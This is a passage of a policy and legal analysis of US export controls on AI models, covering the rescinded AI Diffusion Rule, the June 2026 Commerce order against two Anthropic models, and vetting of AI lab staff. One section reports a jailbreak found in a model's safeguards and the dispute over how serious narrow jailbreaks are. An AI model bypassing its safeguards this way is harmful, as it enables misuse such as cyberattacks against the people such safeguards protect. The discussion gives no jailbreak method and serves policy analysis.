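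The moving exemption corrects only the first of these errors, and only when open-weight developers also use more computing power. It can raise the threshold above 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. The bureau also specified that the number of operations needed to match an open model should not fall as methods improve. This gives exporters certainty that an exempt model will stay exempt.

### The announced rescission

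On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. According to the research company Kharon, the department also complained that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

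Industry had objected from the start. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) names Nvidia among the opponents, and Mondaq's *President Trump Pulls the Plug on Controversial AI Diffusion Rule* mentions complaints about the rule's complexity and its effect on American companies' competitiveness. These objections apply mainly to the limits on chips. Reports of the announcement give no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, which seems to have been dropped because it was part of the same rule.

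GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after Commerce announced its rescission. An agency normally has to publish a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce told GAO, Congress's audit office, that it had only begun that process. In one version of its announcement, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. Other sources treat the rule as no longer in force. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports the rescission in its title, and AGORA labels the rule defunct.

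Official publications support GAO's account. In July 2026, the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) listed the rescission only as a planned regulation. On 7 August 2026, the government's online code of regulations still included weights under 4E091 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed its chip policy that January but did not amend the part of the regulations that contains the control list. As of August 2026, the licence requirement for weights was formally in force, but nobody was enforcing it.

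No replacement had appeared by then either. The bureau sent a final rule on the AI Action Plan to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to the regulatory blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The rule was meant to rescind "portions" of the 2025 framework and introduce a simpler one, so it was unclear whether the entry on weights would survive. As of mid-2026, the bureau aimed to complete the formal rescission by the end of September, Miller & Chevalier reported.

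GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. This conclusion does not restart enforcement. A company that sends controlled weights to an unlisted country without a licence still breaks the regulation, but officials have instructions not to enforce it. Commerce could withdraw those instructions. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

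### Whether weights should be a controlled item

Supporters of such a control can point first to its security conditions. A company that used the AIA exception without meeting them would have made an illegal export. By contrast, California lets developers decide what their security frameworks promise, and Europe's detailed measures are in a voluntary code. The conditions also include a test that an inspector can check with simple arithmetic, which is rare in this field.

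The control also covers transfers that the owner wants to make. If a developer wanted to give a customer abroad a copy of a frontier model, as Mistral did with the model that leaked, a licence requirement would let the government vet the customer first. The rule also advised cloud providers to ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they planned to export a model they were training, which could reveal a planned transfer before the weights existed.

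Export law could also help against insiders. Unlike the espionage charges against Linwei Ding, a charge of deliberately sending controlled weights to China without a licence would not require proof that the employee meant to help the Chinese government. Some advocates also valued the wider framework. MacKenzie, in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as "an important step forward" in thinking about access to advanced technology.

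An export control on model weights is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service that is already willing to break laws against hacking and theft by breaking into an American data centre. The control makes theft harder only where it forces a company to improve its security. It does not do that for weights stored in the United States, and American developers can keep all their copies there if they choose.

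The rule also burdens law-abiding people, many of them in friendly countries. Poland and Portugal belong to both NATO and the European Union but are not on the list of 18 allies. A Polish hospital that wanted to run a frontier model on its own machines, perhaps to keep patient records private, would face a presumption of denial. Because the rule reaches into foreign data centres, it gives developers in other countries a reason to buy chips without American technology once good enough ones exist. Perkins Coie called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex the bureau had ever issued, although the part on weights was much simpler than the part on chips.

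Published models are exempt, so a developer that cannot get a licence to sell its weights to the Polish hospital may still post them online for everyone, including the Chinese government. The bureau thought at the time that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, because small companies and independent safety researchers depend on them and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Open models now trail closed ones by a few months, so a control on closed weights protects less than it did.

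The government could get much of the benefit more directly with a law that required the same protections wherever a developer stores its weights. Such a law would cover American data centres, where the export rule imposes no security conditions, and the Polish hospital would not need a licence. But the owner of the weights could still sell a copy to a company in China, and the government would need some form of export control to restrict such sales.

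## The June 2026 order and when using a model counts as an export

A licence requirement for weights does not affect foreign customers who use a model through an API, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models at all. It lifted the ban 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether using a model can count as an export.

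### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked hacking tasks, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

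At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick explicitly included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

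Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

The reported reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

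The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's side in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic was defending its product and the government its order, and the public evidence does not settle which was right.

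They also disagreed about how good safeguards have to be. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic considered narrower jailbreaks unavoidable for any developer with current methods. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

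After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

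The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so that model stayed off for longer even though it was more heavily safeguarded. This makes some sense, since the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

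### The powers behind the letter

The order of 12 June was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

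Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

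Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 is tied to particular countries, and the order applied equally to people from Canada or Japan. The department could answer that a hostile service would pose as a customer from a friendly country, as Chinese developers used resellers to reach Claude. That would be a good reason to check customers' identities, but it doesn't explain a ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company already knows.

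On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the department's use of section 4817. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the section requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They requested an answer by 26 June, and Lutnick eased the order that day.

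### What exactly was under control

The letter named the models themselves as the controlled items. Mayer Brown writes that the department had previously controlled only a model's weights or source code. Entry 4E091, for instance, covered only weights.

Rozenshtein describes three things the department might have meant to control. If it meant only the weights, the order's legal basis is fairly strong, because the weights are the technology. Such an order would hardly affect customers and would mainly shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

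The department may instead have meant that some of the model's answers were exports. The law defines technology as "information necessary" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The export regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so instructions for building such software could count. Sending those instructions to a customer abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense. But the department would have to say which controlled items the answers helped to produce, and the letter did not name any. This reading also gives no reason to block harmless uses, such as a foreign customer translating a contract.

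Under the broadest reading of the order, any use of the model counts as exporting it, whatever the customer asks. Anthropic understood the order this way, and only this reading explains a ban on all foreign access.

### Whether an answer releases the model

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably does not meet this test. The customer sends and receives text but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release either, because it doesn't reveal the technology to anyone.

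The bureau had taken a similar view of cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry relied on these opinions and that all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. A customer of Fable 5 was in much the same position as a customer of any other online software.

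The treatment of object code also weakens the department's case. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run but people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so the bureau does not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can often use it to reconstruct something close to the source. A customer of an AI model gets even less, because the program stays on the developer's machines.

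Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. This exemption is harder to apply, because software counts as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on, and nobody outside Anthropic could download Fable 5. But the department would have difficulty arguing that the model's answers revealed enough to count as a release and too little to count as publication, since Anthropic had offered the model to the whole public for three days. This argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

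The department might have avoided some of these difficulties by using a different law. The Treasury's sanctions powers apply more broadly to services, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the sanctions law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown mentions that the bureau could also stay within export law and publish a temporary control that describes the abilities it is worried about and applies to every developer, so that companies would know the limit in advance.

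### The best case for the government

The strongest part of the government's case is that nobody can know in advance what a model will write. A company that ships machine parts can check each crate against the control list, but Anthropic can only rely on its safeguards to stop Fable 5 from writing attack software for a customer in a hostile country. If those safeguards were unreliable, cutting off all foreign users might have been the only quick way to prevent an illegal export. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to be justified as this kind of precaution, so the justification depends on how well the safeguards worked, which was in dispute.

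The department could also argue that access gradually transfers the technology, because distillation can pass on many of a model's abilities. Anthropic had itself spent months warning that Chinese developers were distilling Claude. If the US agencies are right about how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the danger was also real for Fable 5 in particular.

The comparison with object code weakens this argument too, since object code does not become a controlled release just because someone could reverse engineer it. Most customers also collect far too few answers to train a model. A rule aimed at distillation would limit the volume of answers or require identity checks. If the risk of distillation made access an export, access to every commercial model would be an export, including access to the older Claude models that the order did not cover.

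Under the published rules, the department had good grounds for controlling copies of the weights and some grounds for controlling answers that contain attack tools, but little support for treating every use of a model as an export.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to it. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion said every day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so a court might have questioned how the company had come to depend on it so quickly.

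Legion asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. It mainly argued that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. This was a sensible choice because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic, which had more at stake than any customer, negotiated instead of suing. The department's theory therefore remains untested, and nothing prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another developer.

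### Congress and remote access

Congress had been working for more than a year on a bill that would give the department part of the power it claimed in June. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, with only Republicans opposed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

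Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says existing law "does not explicitly address remote access". Critics of the June order can cite the bill as evidence that the department did not yet have the power. The department could reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify an existing power, and that the word "explicitly" is consistent with this.

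In June, both versions of the bill were with the Senate Banking Committee (for the Senate version, see the bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Both will lapse unless Congress passes one of them before its term ends in early January 2027. Even if the bill became law, it would settle only part of the dispute, because it covers remote access to items already under US jurisdiction. The department would still have to show that a model is such an item.

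The bill's supporters were mainly concerned that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced chips can rent time on them in other countries. The bureau addressed this in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

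The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

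The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer and faster chip.

This rule restricts remote use by attaching a condition to the sale of hardware, which the bureau undoubtedly may control. If the bureau believed that remote use was itself an export, it would have had less need for this condition, though it may have preferred the legally safer approach. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster confirms, removed entry 4E091. The control list has had no entry for model weights since 19 November 2026.

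### Stolen weights and misused abilities

A government may want to prevent the theft of weights, or to keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. The table compares how two kinds of measure affect different people.

| Person | Better security for the weights | Ban on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| Spy who tries to copy the weights | Makes the theft harder | Little effect |
| Foreign customer who gets past the safeguards | No effect | Cuts the customer off |
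| American customer who gets past the safeguards | No effect | No effect, unless the developer shuts down the model for everyone |
| Foreign developer that collects answers | No effect | Cuts off the supply if identity checks work |

The June order served almost entirely to stop people from using model abilities. As far as public reports show, it did not require Anthropic to encrypt anything, limit outgoing data or reduce the number of copies. A foreign intelligence service already inside Anthropic's network on 12 June could have kept operating there while paying customers were locked out. The ban on foreign employees could in theory have removed a few potential thieves, but Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later, before the public got Fable 5 back.

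Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship. With that data, Anthropic could obey a similar order without a worldwide shutdown. That would make such an order less disruptive, and the government might be more willing to issue one.

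The two aims are connected. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide because nobody else was known to have the weights. If the model had been open-weight, or a state had stolen it, an order to the developer would not have stopped those with copies from using it. A ban on access can also increase the risk of theft, because a foreign government that expects to lose a model its defenders rely on has another reason to want its own copy.

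### What other developers and allies did

OpenAI avoided an order of its own by agreeing to a slower release. On 26 June it announced its GPT-5.6 models and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get them at first. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do and told officials who the partners were. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases, under an executive order that had set up voluntary reviews earlier that month.

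Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of its models. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The pressure on OpenAI suggests a wider concern about such models, although only Anthropic had to withdraw a product from existing users. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary a review can be when the government has just shown what it can do to a developer.

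Foreign governments found that they could lose access to a model overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended that access within days. All the organisations on the list of 26 June were American. The ban also covered foreign AI safety institutes, so Britain's institute could no longer examine a model whose safeguards it had helped to test. At a summit in France that month, G7 members discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

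Chatham House, a British research institute, called the policy changes volatile and argued that cutting off allies weakens the shared evidence and cooperation needed in a crisis. It also doubted that tighter restrictions would stop such abilities from spreading. HSF Kramer advises companies to plan for losing an American model they depend on. One fallback is to run an open-weight model on their own machines, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

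## Security clearances and the vetting of AI staff

The June 2026 order barred every foreign employee of Anthropic from two models, regardless of their jobs. Governments have long used security clearances to decide person by person whom to trust with secrets, and some people want to extend clearances to AI companies. But clearances govern access to classified information, and a private company's weights are not classified.

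### How a US clearance works

A government agency has to sponsor anyone who applies for an American security clearance, and normally does so because a job or contract involves classified information. A private company also needs its own clearance before its staff can do such work, and officials check whether foreigners own or control the company.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about homes, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and relatives abroad. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the answers with criminal, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

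Officials called adjudicators then decide the case under the Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4*, a directive that took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines include foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators weigh both favourable and unfavourable facts, which DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept". If they are still unsure, they must refuse the clearance, because the rules resolve any doubt in favour of national security (the eCFR gives an older version of these rules).

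The guideline on foreign influence matters most for AI researchers, many of whom have family abroad. It covers relatives, friends and business associates whose foreign ties could expose the applicant to pressure, according to *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*, a guide from the law firm Tully Rinckey. People can fail this test without having done anything wrong. In one case (Foreman, 2026), the government also alleged that the applicant preferred another country to the United States. The administrative judge found nothing disqualifying on that point but denied the clearance over foreign influence, after the applicant had waited almost two and a half years for a decision.

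For employees of private companies, the news and recruitment site ClearanceJobs gives an average wait of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. Adjudication takes more than half of that time in both cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives much shorter times for early 2026, 57 and 44 days, but these cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

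A 243-day wait for a clearance would be very long for an AI company. Closed models have a three-month lead over open ones, and a new researcher could wait several months longer than that before being allowed to start. Agencies can grant interim clearances to shorten the delay.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. It has phased out these reviews in favour of continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review*. Automated systems now check for new arrests, debts and other warning signs between investigations. A clearance only makes a person eligible for access, and they still need a work-related reason to see a particular secret.

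Only US citizens can get a clearance, as LawAI points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. The report adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people in Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

### Why clearances do not cover weights

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. OpenAI and Anthropic own their weights, so their engineers don't need a clearance to handle them, and a Top Secret clearance doesn't give an official the right to see them.

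The government vets some people who never see classified material. SEAD 4 also applies to "sensitive positions", and in one case (Department of Defense, 2017), a judge assessed the trustworthiness of someone with ties to Afghanistan and granted them access to sensitive information. But this vetting requires a connection to government work, which most AI researchers don't have.

A company can copy parts of the clearance process. It can hire investigators, ask for references and look up court records, but it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" for this reason and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law.

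### Legal routes to mandatory vetting

Contract terms are the easiest way to require vetting. Defence and intelligence contracts already require clearances for staff who work with classified material, and an agency that buys access to a model could also demand checks on everyone who can reach its weights. This would need no new law. NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, already offers companies help with vetting. But a company can turn the contract down, or keep a separate copy of the model for the government and vet only the staff who manage that copy.

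Before the government could classify a commercial model, it would have to gain control of the model, for example by paying for its development. Everyone who handled the weights would then need a clearance, and the company would have to move the weights to approved buildings and networks. The company would find it very hard to keep serving the public from other firms' data centres. Classification is more practical for a special version, such as one that an agency has trained further on secret documents.

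Congress could instead require background checks by law without classifying anything. It did this for dangerous pathogens in 2002, and people who work with them now need an FBI check, even in private laboratories. An AI law would have to define the models and jobs it covered, choose an agency with access to the necessary records, and let rejected employees appeal. It could allow foreigners to hold these jobs, since the work would not involve classified information.

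The most sweeping precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which designates information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data". This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection to the government. A similar law for AI would solve the problem of ownership, but Congress would have to define the protected category precisely. A definition based on computing power would become outdated, as the export threshold did, and a broad one could make it illegal to discuss published research.

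The nuclear rule has also been hard to enforce against publishers. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

The part of nuclear law that governs access to material fits weights better. The Department of Energy applies SEAD 4 to people who need access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, as well as to those who need classified documents. Both plutonium and a file of weights are dangerous even in the hands of someone who doesn't know how they were made. A law modelled on this rule could require vetting for the few people who can move the file, without restricting research papers or conversations.

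### How much American AI research depends on foreigners

A rule that admitted only citizens would exclude many researchers, though the usual figures do not show how many. The best-known figure is that 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET took the 100 most-published authors, the 100 most-cited and the 100 with the highest combined impact between 2010 and 2021, then removed duplicates, which left 217 people. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

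About 74% of the 217 people worked mainly at universities during those years, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when CSET checked. They are a poor sample of the staff at a frontier AI company today. "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" also includes people who have since become US citizens and Americans who took a degree abroad. A citizens-only rule would therefore exclude fewer than the 70% in that category, but CSET had no citizenship data to show how many fewer.

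Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the other common figure, 38%, as the share of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China. The number appears on a web page presented as version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, but the original tracker used it for a different measure. According to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), 38% was the Chinese-educated share of top researchers working at US institutions in 2022, up from 27% in 2019. Among all authors in the sample, wherever they worked, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found 47%, up from 29%.

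There are good reasons to distrust the newer page. MacroPolo, the research group behind the original, has closed and said it will publish nothing more on its site. The page also gives 16% as the share of top China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019, while *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 37% from the original data.

Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who had worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. One of those who returned to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. He took valuable knowledge home without stealing anything, and no background check would have prevented that. Strict rules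 could add to such losses if researchers barred from working on the best American models take jobs in China.

### Who wants what

Few people have publicly proposed clearances for every frontier researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner comes close in "Lock Down the Labs", where he calls for extreme vetting, security clearances and work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence. He considers these measures necessary to keep a determined state out.

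Some officials have considered excluding people by nationality. In 2025, nationals of adversary countries were banned from three nuclear weapons laboratories. Paul Dabbar, the former Energy Department official, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that year that it should consider extending the ban to all the department's laboratories. In 2026, administration officials floated the idea of barring foreign employees at private AI companies from frontier models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the proposal out of that June's executive order.

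Just Security's article instead recommends checks that get stricter as an employee's access becomes more dangerous. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard has a similar scheme, and Nevo includes personnel security in his proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

Kraus (2025) argues in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that employers, perhaps with government help, can deter espionage through better cybersecurity and vetting, without closing off immigration. He expects only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers to steal secrets, and thinks China can gain only a limited amount from copying because it is already close behind.

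AI companies already vet staff and control access to their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which Anthropic said it had strict personnel vetting and monitored insider risk. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want tighter controls on employee access after an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI.

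ITIF, a technology policy institute, opposes alienating Chinese or other foreign researchers and wants a special visa for them, along with better security measures. CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* recommends that the government address legitimate security concerns but avoid broad restrictions. Both positions are compatible with graded vetting if the grades depend on what people can access and what they have done. Supporters of clearances have a harder time accommodating foreign researchers because clearances come with a citizenship requirement.

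### Four employees under a graded scheme

Graded vetting builds on the technology control plan, which defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security's article suggests that AI companies also log employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

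The four employees below are invented. The checks follow Just Security's proposal, with controls from the SL5 draft where it is more detailed.

| Employee | Access | Checks beforehand | Controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, Canadian, app designer | Released products | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Confidentiality agreement |
| Jun, Chinese, researcher | Questions to unreleased models | Review of foreign contacts and conduct | Logs of questions and answers, reports of new foreign contacts |
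| Sofia, German, safety tester | Tests of whether a model can help build weapons | The same review, plus a check of export rules | Restricted workspace, logs |
| Daniel, American, systems engineer | Can move raw weights | Detailed questionnaire, interviews, financial review | Continuous vetting, a second person's approval, limits after leaving |

Maya, a designer, can do little more than a paying customer, so Just Security's proposal would require only a brief check. The much stricter SL5 draft would require even staff at the lowest of its five sensitivity levels to complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and to be screened again every 18 months. That is a lot of personal information to collect from someone with no access to secrets, and the company would then have to protect a file that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

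Jun's nationality alone would not keep him from the unreleased models. The review uses a test from the arms export rules, based on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Read literally, the test would cover nearly every recent immigrant from China, since a weekly call to one's parents is continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The company would have to judge which contacts matter, because a brother who works at a state weapons institute poses a much greater risk than a mother who teaches at a village school.

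Sofia's job is to get dangerous answers out of the model, and some of those answers may count as controlled technology. Licence exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. If an answer falls under the arms rules, the government's policy is to deny a licence for Chinese nationals. Nobody knows in advance what the model will write, so the company would probably have to refuse if Jun asked to join Sofia's team, though he could keep his other work.

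Daniel has the most dangerous access of the four, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to him because he is American. Under Just Security's proposal, the company would adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines and examine his debts and foreign ties as closely as anyone else's. The SL5 draft would place him at the highest clearance level, with interviews, referees and new screening every 13 months. He could not handle the weights alone, and at least one of the two people approving an operation would need the same level of company clearance as his.

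The scheme works less well for training methods, which Jun can carry in his head. A company that vetted staff only according to their access to weights would check Jun less thoroughly than it checked Daniel, even though a Chinese developer with enough chips might prefer to recruit Jun.

### Employment law in California

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks. An employer that uses a report from an outside investigator must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The applicant also has a right to request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony quoted by Just Security that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment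 candidate".

A foreign agent could learn from the report what the investigators had found and what they had missed. But the right to a copy also protects honest applicants, who can correct mistakes such as being confused with someone of the same name. Congress could override the disclosure rule for a few defined jobs and leave the rest of the law in place. Alternatively, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, but the applicant would then have trouble challenging it.

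State and federal laws prevent companies from copying the security clearance system in full. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a company there can hold former employees to secrecy but can hardly keep them from working for a rival. The state also protects most employees who use cannabis off duty, with an exception for jobs that require a federal clearance or background investigation. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

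A company cannot legally refuse to hire Chinese people as a precaution against espionage, because federal law forbids discrimination by national origin. The law also forbids discriminating against permanent residents and refugees by citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the employer to do so. An employer that turned away a permanent resident because she was born in Shanghai could face a lawsuit even if it sincerely feared espionage.

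### The record of the China Initiative

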